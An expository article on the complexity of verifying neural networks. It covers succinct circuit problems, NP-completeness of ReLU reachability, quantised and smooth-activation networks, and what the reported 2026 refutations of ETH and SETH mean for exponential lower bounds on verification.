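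The lifting lemma cannot carry hardness over from circuit value to AND, because it needs a local reduction and none exists. Suppose one did, and apply it to a circuit that outputs 0. The resulting string would contain a 0, which the reduction computed from a few bits of the circuit's description. Every circuit whose description has those same bits would then also output 0. But a large circuit can compute the parity of its constants, and if it outputs 0, flipping a constant that the reduction did not read changes the output to 1.

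### How the form of a property determines its class

A general theorem covers AND, circuit value and every other yes-or-no question about a table. It uses machines that guess some bits and then accept or reject. Each machine produces a string that lists the results of every possible sequence of guesses in order, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If the machine guesses an input and runs a circuit on it, this string is the circuit's truth table. Veith (1995), in *Succinct Representation and Leaf Languages*, proved that the succinct version of a question A is complete for the class of problems we get by asking A about such strings.

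*Leaf languages and string compression* (Lohrey, 2008) lists several cases. Asking whether the string contains a 1 gives NP, and asking whether it is all 1s gives coNP. PSPACE comes from a question that a machine with a fixed number of states could answer by reading the string once from left to right. Such a machine can also check whether the string is all 1s, but it can stop at the first 0. In the PSPACE case, any entry may change the machine's state, so the order of the entries matters.

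The circuit compresses the table by the same amount in all these cases, and only the question differs. Questions about behaviour differ in the same way:

| Form of the property | Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input passes | The network never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is ahead and closing | coNP-complete | One input can refute it |
| Every pair of similar inputs gets the same answer | Changing an applicant's sex never changes a loan decision | coNP-complete | Two inputs can refute it |
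| At least a given fraction of inputs passes | At least 99.9% of all possible images get a permitted label | PP-complete | The answer depends on an exact count |
| For every x there is a y | For every sticker, there is a road sign that it fails to disguise | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Refuting it means ruling out every y |
| Feeding outputs back in leads to a bad state | A controller that updates its own memory eventually opens the wrong valve | PSPACE-complete | A run can take 2^n steps but needs little memory |
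| A player can force a win on a succinct game graph | Some controller can keep a plant safe whatever disturbances occur | EXPTIME-complete | Moves and replies alternate over exponentially many positions |
| An exponentially large colouring exists | Every possible request can get one of three time slots without a clash | NEXP-complete | The proposed solution is exponentially long |

The classes come from published theorems about circuits, graphs and games. Applying each theorem to a network's behaviour takes a short extra argument, usually a construction that puts one or more copies of the network inside a larger circuit.

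Some properties concern pairs of inputs rather than single inputs. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two similar inputs get similar outputs, wherever they are in the input space. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out that only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample to global robustness. We can treat the pair as a single input of 2n bits and have the checking circuit run the network twice. For the 784-pixel images, the table grows from about 10^236 entries to about 10^472. The problem stays in coNP because the proof of a "no" is only twice as long.

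*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that three properties of this kind are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Non-interference means that a secret part of the input does not affect the output. Monotonicity means, for example, that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Counterfactual fairness means that changing a protected attribute does not change the classification. The hardness proof for non-interference treats the whole input as secret, so the property holds exactly when the network's output is constant. Wurm then builds a network whose output is constant exactly when a given formula is unsatisfiable.

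If a property only has to hold for 99.9% of inputs, one failure no longer refutes it. For circuits, this is the counting problem given as an example of PP, and *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* lists it as PP-complete. For networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that computing the exact share of inputs with a property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying settings of a formula.

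PP contains coNP, so the fraction question is at least as hard as the question about every input. In practice it is often easier, because random tests can estimate a fraction. In 10,000 random tests, we would expect about one failure if the network passes on 99.99% of inputs and about 100 if it passes on 99%. The question is hard when the true fraction is extremely close to the threshold. To detect a difference of one input in 2^n near a threshold of one half, we would need on the order of 2^(2n) random tests, far more than the 2^n needed to try every input once.

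Other questions about the count are not easy either. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* starts from Borchert and Stephan's theorem that every property that depends only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1 is UP-hard, unless it holds for all circuits or for none. UP is the class of NP problems that can be formulated so that every "yes" has exactly one short proof. Theorists don't know whether all of UP is in P.

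The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP by alternating "for every" and "there is". At its second level, Π2 contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes a quick test?", and Σ2 contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes the test?". The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE.

For example, an attacker may have trained a network to have a backdoor, a small patch of pixels that makes the network choose the attacker's class when placed over part of any image. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is Σ2-complete if each pixel in the patch takes a value from a finite list. A network has no backdoor if every patch fails on some image, so deciding whether a network is free of backdoors is Π2-complete. To show that a backdoor exists, we would have to name a patch and prove that it works on every image, which is itself a coNP problem.

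A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a fixed place has only 512 versions, so 512 ordinary verification problems would settle the question, but a 10 by 10 patch has about 10^30. Wurm shows that polynomially many robustness checks cannot replace checking every version in general, unless the higher levels of the hierarchy collapse into lower ones.

Suppose a circuit F takes n bits and returns n bits, which become its next input. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2014) shows that deciding whether a chosen bit is 0 after 2^n rounds is PSPACE-complete, because one pass through F can simulate one step of a machine with limited memory. *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) proves that deciding whether repeatedly applying a circuit ever leads from all zeros to all ones is also PSPACE-complete.

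If F adds 1 to a 64-bit number, the run from all zeros to all ones takes about 1.8 × 10^19 steps. We can predict the result of repeated addition without doing every step, but nobody knows such a shortcut for arbitrary circuits. A computer that follows the run needs to store only the current state and a step counter, so the problem is in PSPACE. Someone who claims the bad state is reachable can name it in n bits, but confirming the claim may take exponentially many passes.

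*The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) describes a game played on a circuit whose memory cells hold the current state. At each step, the environment sets some of the circuit's inputs and the system sets the others. The system wins if an output called BAD never becomes 1. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) reports that deciding whether the system can win takes linear time when the game graph is written out, but is EXPTIME-complete when formulas describe the graph.

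*Reachability Switching Games* (2017) uses the theorem behind this jump, which is that machines with polynomial memory that can switch between "there is a move" and "for every reply" can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. The complexity also depends on how long the game can last. Bläser and Czerner report that generalised chess drops from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete if a rule ends the game in a draw after polynomially many moves without progress.

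These results are about whether *any* winning strategy exists. If we have already trained a network to play for the system, its reply in each state is fixed. Only the environment still has choices, so we only have to check whether those choices can lead to a bad state. This is reachability in a compressed graph, so it is in PSPACE.

Suppose each of 2^n possible requests needs one of three time slots, and a small circuit decides which pairs of requests must not share a slot. This is the 3-colouring problem on a compressed graph. Williams states a theorem that the succinct version of every known NP-complete problem is NEXP-complete. Ordinary 3-colouring is NP-complete, so its succinct version is NEXP-complete. A full list of slots would have 2^n entries, so writing out a solution would take exponential time.

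Checking a given network that assigns the slots is much easier than deciding whether any valid assignment exists, which is NEXP-complete. The check is in coNP because a single pair of clashing requests in the same slot is enough to refute the network. Deciding whether some network of a fixed, manageable size can assign the slots correctly falls in between. This problem is in Σ2 because it amounts to deciding whether there is a setting of the weights for which every pair of requests passes.

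### Being in EXPTIME and being EXPTIME-complete

Trying every input takes 2^n runs of the checking circuit, and each run takes time polynomial in the circuit's size. Succinct AND is therefore in EXPTIME, but this doesn't show that it is hard, because EXPTIME also contains easy problems such as sorting a list.

EXPTIME-completeness would also require a quick translation from every problem in EXPTIME into succinct AND. For example, we could turn any position in generalised chess into a small circuit that outputs 1 on every input exactly when White can force a win. If White could not force a win, a single input would be a short proof of that, even though the game might last for exponentially many moves. Theorists know of no such short proofs.

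If the translation existed for every problem in EXPTIME, then EXPTIME would equal coNP. It would also equal NP, because reversing the answers to an EXPTIME problem gives another EXPTIME problem. PSPACE and the polynomial hierarchy lie between NP and EXPTIME, so they would be the same class too. Most theorists don't believe these classes are all equal, but nobody has disproved it, so whether succinct AND is EXPTIME-complete remains open.

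Bläser and Czerner call it a well-known phenomenon that succinct versions of problems are exponentially harder. This has been proven for circuit value, whose succinct version is EXPTIME-complete, but it is only a conjecture for AND, whose succinct version could be solved in polynomial time if P equalled NP. A proof that checking every input is EXPTIME-complete would show that P differs from NP, because NP would then equal EXPTIME, which is known to differ from P.

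## How hard is it to verify an ordinary feedforward network?

Verifying a ReLU network is coNP-complete even when its inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. The proof for circuits does not cover this case, because a counterexample might have too many digits to write down. The first published proof, from 2017, had a mistake in each half, and corrections followed in 2021.

The standard version of the problem is called reachability. Given a network and two lists of linear inequalities, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, we must decide whether some input that satisfies the first list produces an output that satisfies the second. To verify a property, we describe a violation in this form and check that the answer is "no". For the picture of a handwritten 7, the input inequalities keep every pixel within its allowed range, and a violation is an output in which another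 digit scores at least as high as "7". Verifying this property takes nine reachability questions, one for each of the other digits.

Reachability turns out to be NP-complete, which makes verification coNP-complete.

### A short proof that an output is reachable

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early verifier for ReLU networks and argued that reachability is in NP because we can guess an input, run the network on it and check the inequalities. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) pointed out that a proof in NP has to be short, and this argument doesn't limit how many digits the guessed input needs.

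For other kinds of equations, a solution can have too many digits to write out. The solutions of x² = 2 have digits that never end. Starting with 2 and squaring n times gives 2^(2^n), which has more than 2^n binary digits even though n short equations define it. ReLU networks cannot multiply two variables, so the equations that describe them might have simpler solutions, but that needs a proof.

Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing something else. A ReLU is active if it passes its input on unchanged, and inactive if it outputs 0. An activation pattern records which ReLUs are active, using one bit for each, so it is always short. The rest of the argument is as follows:

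1. Guess an activation pattern.
2. If the pattern makes a ReLU active, replace max(0, t) with t and add the inequality t ≥ 0. If the pattern makes it inactive, replace max(0, t) with 0 and add t ≤ 0.
3. Only weighted sums remain, so the output is now a linear function of the input. Together with the inequalities on inputs and outputs, this gives a linear program, which is a system of linear equations and inequalities.
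4. Solve the linear program, which takes polynomial time.

Any solution is an input that produces the desired output, because the added inequalities ensure that the network follows the guessed activation pattern on that input. Conversely, every input has some activation pattern, so if a suitable input exists, at least one guess leads to a solution.

For example, let h(x) = max(0, 1/2 - x) + max(0, x - 1/2), which is the distance between x and 1/2. Can h output 1/2 when x lies between 0 and 1? There are two ReLUs and therefore four patterns:

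| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Condition on x | Output | Where the output is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 - x | x = 0 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≥ 1/2 | x - 1/2 | x = 1 |
| Active | Active | x = 1/2 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 1/2 | 0 | Nowhere |

The answer is yes, and either of the first two patterns proves it.

This argument also fills a gap in the 2017 proof, which guesses an input without showing that a short enough one exists. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So whenever an output is reachable, some input of polynomial length reaches it, as *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) explains. Guessing an input is therefore a valid method.

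The same method works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, because we can guess which piece each neuron is on. A single linear program covers all the inputs that share a pattern, so the difficulty comes from the number of patterns rather than the infinite number of inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network without any ReLUs needs only one linear program. A network with 10 ReLUs has 1,024 patterns to try, however many inputs and weights it has, and one with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10^90.

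### Turning a formula into a network

To show that reachability is NP-hard, we turn a 3SAT formula into a network that can reach a certain output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, known as gadgets, do the logic:

| Purpose | Calculation | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 - x | |
| p OR q OR r | 1 - max(0, 1 - p - q - r) | |
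| AND of m clauses | Add up the m clause values | m |
| Test that x is 0 or 1 | max(0, 1/2 - x) + max(0, x - 1/2) - 1/2 | 0 |

In the OR gadget, if p, q and r are all 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The AND gadget needs no ReLU, because the clause values sum to m only if all are 1. The last gadget is h(x) - 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

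For example, the formula (a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b OR c) has two clauses. The first becomes 1 - max(0, 1 - a - b - c). In the second, a and b are negated, so we replace them with 1 - a and 1 - b, which gives 1 - max(0, a + b - c - 1). The two expressions must sum to 2, and the test must give 0 for each of a, b and c.

| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Sum | Test results | Accepted? |
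|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | -1/2, -1/2, -1/2 | No |

The other five settings of 0s and 1s all pass, and they all satisfy the formula. The network has eight ReLUs, two for each variable and one for each clause, so the number of ReLUs grows only linearly with the number of variables and clauses. A verifier that proves "the sum is never 2 while all the tests are 0" has proved that the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for verifying networks would therefore also decide satisfiability quickly.

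The last row shows why the test matters. If every variable is 1/2, every negated variable is too, so the three parts of each clause add up to 3/2 and the OR gadget outputs 1. Without a working test, the network would accept this input for every 3SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one.

The 2017 proof had this problem. Its test computed max(0, e - x) + max(0, x - 1 + e) for a very small number e, and required a result between 0 and e. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test, not only values within e of 0 or 1, as Katz and colleagues had stated. For example, if e is 0.1 and x is 0.5, both ReLUs output 0, which is an allowed result. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with the one in the table, and Katz and colleagues repaired it in a different way in an extended version of their article. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself.

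Some of these gadgets use neurons that output a weighted sum without applying a ReLU. If every hidden neuron must use a ReLU, two ReLU neurons can replace each neuron that lacks one, because t = max(0, t) - max(0, -t).

### Small networks and simple weights

We might hope that only elaborate networks are hard to verify, but Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. For the formula above, their network computes

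y = h(a) + h(b) + h(c) - max(0, 1 - a - b - c) - max(0, a + b - c - 1)

with all inputs between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can be 3/2. Each h is at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 only when its input is 0 or 1. The last two terms subtract something whenever a clause fails. So y reaches 3/2 only for a setting of 0s and 1s that satisfies both clauses. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3/2, (1, 1, 0) gives 1/2, and setting everything to 1/2 gives 0.

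Sälzer and Lange also prove that reachability stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is -c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d, such as -1, 0 and 1. If the inequalities may relate several inputs to one another, the values -c and c are enough to make the problem NP-hard. It also stays NP-hard when each ReLU has only one input, as long as some other neurons can add up values without a ReLU.

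Verification does get easier if the network has few inputs and only one hidden layer. With two inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line. The lines from 300 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, and the activation pattern is constant inside each region. We can therefore solve one linear program per region instead of trying 2^300 patterns. With five inputs, there are at most about 20 billion regions. The number of regions grows roughly like n^d for n ReLUs and d inputs, which is polynomial in n for any fixed d.

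The exponent may be hard to avoid. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies a related problem, deciding whether a network with two hidden layers computes a function that one hidden layer could also compute. If satisfiability takes exponential time, as many theorists conjecture, the exponent for this problem must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Deep networks can be hard to verify even with few inputs. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), reachability is NP-complete even for deep networks with one input and four neurons per layer.

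### Does rounding make verification harder?

Computers round real numbers, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on the actual machine. Jia and Rinard found such failures: a verifier had proved a network robust in real arithmetic, but its floating-point version had counterexamples. Quantised networks round even more coarsely, using numbers of perhaps 8 bits to save time and memory.

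Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard under two conditions. The specification must be a bit-vector formula, which treats numbers as rows of bits and can apply AND, OR and NOT to every position at once. The number of bits per neuron, or bit width, must be given as part of the problem and written in binary. They compared this result with NP-completeness for real-valued networks and concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify, a comparison other researchers repeated.

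Their proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. Suppose we want to know whether, for every u, there is an e such that for every v some condition holds. There are four combinations of u and v, so each neuron gets four bits, one per combination:

| Variable | Bits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0101 | Lists the value of u in each combination |
| v | 0011 | Lists the value of v in each combination |
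| e | pqpq | The input chooses p and q, since e may depend on u but not on v |

The specification applies the condition to all four positions at once and requires the result to be 1111. If the condition is "e differs from u", the input p = 1, q = 0 gives e = 1010 and makes the formula true. If the condition is "e equals v", e would have to be 0011, which does not have the form pqpq, so the formula is false.

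A formula with k "for every" variables needs neurons with 2^k bits. For k = 100, we can write the bit width in binary as a 1 followed by 100 zeros, but a single number of that width has about 1.3 × 10^30 bits. An input can no longer serve as a short proof, because it is exponentially longer than the question.

Alsmann and colleagues separate these conditions. In their terms, a network is already quantised if its weights are stored in the same format that it calculates with. Otherwise, the question supplies a network with rational weights and states the format separately, with the bit width in binary. Their results for reachability are:

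| Network and arithmetic | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point with a fixed exponent width, precision stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating-point, format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXP |

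The description of an already quantised network contains numbers of the full width, so an input is not much longer than the problem instance and can serve as a short proof for either kind of specification. The problem is still NP-hard, because the 3SAT gadgets need only simple weights such as -1, 0, 1/2 and 1, and sums no larger than the number of clauses.

When the format is stated separately, linear inequalities keep the problem in NP because linear programs have short solutions. The proof assumes that rounding the network's weights takes polynomial time. This is a substantial assumption when the width is enormous, because 1/3 rounded to 2^100 binary places is far too long to write out.

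Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer specification language, not to quantisation. Their table supports the narrower conclusion that the jump requires both bit-vector formulas and a bit width written in binary, since bit-vector formulas make no difference for networks that are already quantised.

Henzinger and colleagues were partly right to say that the extra hardness comes from the network. Without a network, satisfiability for these bit-vector formulas is only NP-complete, even with widths written in binary, because their operations treat each bit position separately. A quantised network can move bits from one position to another when it rounds, and the proof uses this to copy p and q along the row. But a network running on hardware with 8-bit or 64-bit numbers belongs in the "already quantised" row, where the problem is NP-complete.

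### A succinct graph inside the quantised problem

To show that the fixed-point problem is no harder than PSPACE, Alsmann and colleagues turn it into a search for a path through a succinctly described graph. The idea is to check the network's arithmetic one bit at a time, starting from the right, as in school arithmetic. Suppose a neuron computes y = 3x and we want to check that x = 3 gives y = 9. In binary, these are 0011 and 1001:

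| Position from the right | Bit of x | 3 × bit + previous carry | Bit of y | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The carry never exceeds 2, however long the numbers are. We therefore don't have to remember the digits that we have already checked.

For a whole network, each state records the current position, one carry for each sum, the guessed activation pattern and some information about rounding. It also includes a few bits to track the specification, such as whether two numbers that should be equal have agreed so far. Even if the numbers have 2^100 bits, the position takes only about 100 bits to write down, so each state has a short description.

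The states are the vertices of a graph, with an edge from one state to another if reading the next bits leads from the first to the second. The graph has exponentially many vertices, but a short program can check whether an edge exists. A path from the starting state to an accepting state spells out, bit by bit, an input and output that meet the specification. Galperin and Wigderson had already shown that finding a path in such a graph is in PSPACE, and the midpoint search for succinct connectivity does this in polynomial space.

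The 1983 work on succinct graphs applies to feedforward networks only in the unusual setting where an input has exponentially many digits. Each vertex of the graph is a stage in reading those digits, so the graph is exponentially large.

Floating-point numbers cause an additional problem. Before adding two of them, a computer must shift one to line up their digits. If the exponents differ by a million, the check has to store a million bits. A fixed exponent width limits this shift, so the PSPACE method still works. This covers some practical cases, such as the common formats bf16 and fp32, which both use 8 exponent bits but differ in precision. For general floating-point formats, Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in PSPACE or harder.

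### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, such as the sigmoid, e^x / (1 + e^x), which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises from -1 to 1. Neither function consists of finitely many straight pieces, so guessing an activation pattern does not reduce verification to a linear program.

For such networks, it is not clear whether an exact method exists. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(max(0, x) + 1). They proved that an algorithm can verify all these networks exactly if and only if an algorithm can solve a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. The problem is to decide whether any given statement about real numbers is true, when the statement may use addition, multiplication, comparison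 and the exponential function. Tarski's problem was still open when they wrote.

One direction of the equivalence is fairly simple, because we can write sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU using the exponential function. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues had to build multiplication from networks that only add values and apply activation functions. They first build the natural logarithm using the identity ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x), which holds for 0 < x < 1. Multiplication of positive numbers then follows from ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b). NLReLU is much less common than sigmoid and tanh, and they left open whether the equivalence holds without it.

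The difficulty depends on requiring an exact answer. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that reachability is NP-complete for sigmoid and similar functions if the answer may be off by a small stated tolerance. Exactness is also less of a problem on a real computer, which replaces the sigmoid with a program that returns a rounded number. If that program is fast, the network is again a Boolean circuit with finitely many inputs, and verifying a pointwise property is in coNP.

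## Does coNP-completeness mean that verification must take exponential time?

Nobody has proved that a coNP-complete problem needs exponential time, or even more than polynomial time. Theorists used to fill this gap by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, but OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Weaker assumptions still imply that the worst networks take nearly exponential time to verify. The exponential growth is in the number of input bits, though, so a huge network with few input bits can be easy to check.

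### What completeness proves

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) measure hard problems by their power index, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The index is roughly the smallest α for which some algorithm solves the problem in 2^(L^α) steps on inputs of length L. A problem with a polynomial-time algorithm has index 0, and one that needs 2^L steps has index 1.

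Every EXPTIME-complete problem B provably has an index above 0. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problem A is solvable in about 2^n steps but not in 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1. Because B is complete, A reduces to it. Suppose the reduction turns an input of length n into one of length n^3. An algorithm that solved B in 2^(L^0.3) steps on inputs of length L would then solve A in about 2^(n^0.9) steps, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every exponent below 1/3, so the index of B is at least 1/3. If the reduction produces longer inputs, the bound is smaller but still above 0.

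This argument can't be used for coNP-complete problems, because nobody knows of such a problem A in coNP. The index of network verification could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A proof that verification is EXPTIME-hard would show that the index is above 0, but it would also imply that NP equals EXPTIME, which is unlikely.

Even a proof that P differs from NP would exclude only polynomial time. It would permit n^(log n) steps, for example, or 2^(√n) (logarithms here are to base 2):

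| Steps | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^18 |
| n^(log n) | 2 × 10^13 | 10^30 | 4 × 10^119 |
| 2^(√n) | 1,024 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^301 |
| 2^n | 10^30 | 10^301 | 10^301,030 |

An algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps isn't polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it finishes in seconds on an ordinary computer. A polynomial algorithm that takes n^100 steps would need 10^300 of them at the same n. So we could infer little from P ≠ NP about whether we can check all inputs of a particular size.

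### Two exponential time hypotheses

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, in 1999. In its original form, which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) restates, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps times a polynomial in the formula's length. The constant may be tiny, but the growth is still exponential. If c is 0.001, 2^(cn) doubles with every thousand extra variables.

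The strong version, SETH, is about kSAT, in which each clause has at most k literals. It is the hypothesis that for every ε > 0, there is some k for which kSAT takes 2^((1-ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, no algorithm can do much better than trying every setting when k is large.

Both hypotheses would carry over to ReLU networks, because the reduction from 3SAT uses one input per variable. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, we don't need the gadget that tests for this. For each clause p OR q OR r, we take the ReLU from its gadget, max(0, 1 - p - q - r), and add these up. The total is the number of false clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the output is always at least 1. The network has n inputs and one ReLU per clause. A verifier that took 2^(cn) steps times a polynomial in the network's size would therefore solve 3SAT just as fast, which would contradict ETH if c is small enough.

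One ReLU is also enough for a clause with k literals, since 1 minus their sum is positive only when all of them are 0. So if SETH is true, no algorithm can verify networks with n binary inputs in 2^(0.99n) steps, even if they have only one hidden layer.

The same approach works when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) builds a network with four ReLUs per clause whose maximum output is (m - u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves false. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so fractional inputs cannot make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable.

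### The October 2026 refutations

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that counts the satisfying settings of a kSAT formula in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps for every fixed k. Anthropic independently announced one too. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c > 0 the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn), which refutes both ETH and SETH.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the idea with the formula (a OR b) AND (b OR c). Five of the eight settings of a, b and c satisfy both clauses. We can't get this number by counting each clause's satisfying settings separately and multiplying, because the clauses share b. The algorithm replaces b in the second clause with the blend (1 - T) × b + T × c. Each clause scores 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, with values in between for blends. Multiplying the two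 scores for each setting and adding up the products gives 5 - 2T.

At T = 1, the second clause depends only on c, so the formula splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 satisfying settings. The total there is their product, 3. The total is linear in T with slope -2, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the answer. For larger formulas, the total is a more complicated polynomial in T. The algorithm reconstructs it from several values of T at which the formula almost splits into smaller parts. An appendix to OpenAI's paper proves the best bound by a different method.

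None of this helps with formulas small enough to write down. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant hidden in the O were 3, the general bound would be lower than 2^n only above about 10^126 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that even the better of the paper's two algorithms tries every setting of the variables when the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

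### What still supports an exponential bound

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), under which satisfiability has power index 1. They prove that SH holds exactly when no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1-ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because n / √log n eventually exceeds n^0.99. If SH is true, no verifier can handle all networks with n binary inputs in 2^(n^0.99) steps. The same limit applies if n is the number of nonzero weights, because the reduction uses only a few weights per clause.

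A stronger hypothesis also survives. Cygan and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm solves formulas with clauses of *any* length in 2^((1-ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. The new algorithms need a fixed limit on clause length. We could split long clauses into short ones, but that adds variables, 97 of them for a clause with 100 literals. A ReLU network avoids this problem, because one ReLU handles a clause of any length. The conjecture therefore implies the same bound for networks with n binary inputs as SETH did:

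| Assumption | Running time it would rule out for n binary inputs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Polynomial | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 2^(n^0.99) | Open |
| ETH | 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | False |
| SETH | 2^(0.99n) | False |
| Cygan and colleagues' conjecture | 2^(0.99n) | Open |

Except in the first row, the excluded times may include an extra factor that is polynomial in the network's size.

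The assumptions that remain could also turn out to be false. Earlier in October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other standard hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to 0. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time that grows roughly as n² and n³, and theorists had assumed that these exponents were optimal. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

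These improvements are tiny. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. But both hypotheses reduce to a problem about triangles in graphs that many had come to regard as one of the most reliably hard in the field, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall. Decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm turned out to be weaker evidence of hardness than they had seemed.

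All four refuted hypotheses were precise statements about exponents. P ≠ NP is a much weaker statement, so it could easily be true even though they are false. SH is closer to ETH, and I trust it less than P ≠ NP.

### Seeing only a network's outputs

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that the refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds that don't rely on any hypothesis. Such a bound is easy to prove when the person checking a network can run it but can't see its weights.

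Suppose a network takes n bits and we want to prove that it never outputs 1 by querying it. If the first 2^n - 1 different queries all return 0, the network might always output 0, or it might output 1 on the one remaining input, so we need the last query too. In the worst case, a method that only queries the network therefore needs all 2^n queries, whether or not P equals NP. Choosing queries at random doesn't help much, since we would still have to query half of all possible inputs to have an even chance of finding a single failure.

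Knowing that the network is small doesn't help either, because a single ReLU can pick out one input. For example, max(0, x₁ - x₂ + x₃ - 1) outputs 1 on 101 and 0 on the other seven 3-bit inputs. A similar network with 100 inputs has 100 weights and one bias, but if an output of 1 counts as a failure, finding that failure by queries alone can take 2^100 attempts, or about 10^30.

Anyone who can read the weights can find the failure at once, because a positive weight means that the corresponding bit is 1 and a negative weight means that it is 0. The query argument relied on two networks that had given identical answers so far, but their weights differ, so anyone who reads them can tell the networks apart without another query.

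Most networks are much harder to read than this one, so a failure may be harder to find in their weights. Still, the query bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that can read the weights. Williams remarks that a function with a small circuit has a highly regular truth table, and an algorithm with access to the circuit might exploit that regularity. To rule out every polynomial-time method of analysing the weights, we would have to prove that P differs from NP.

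### Exponential in what?

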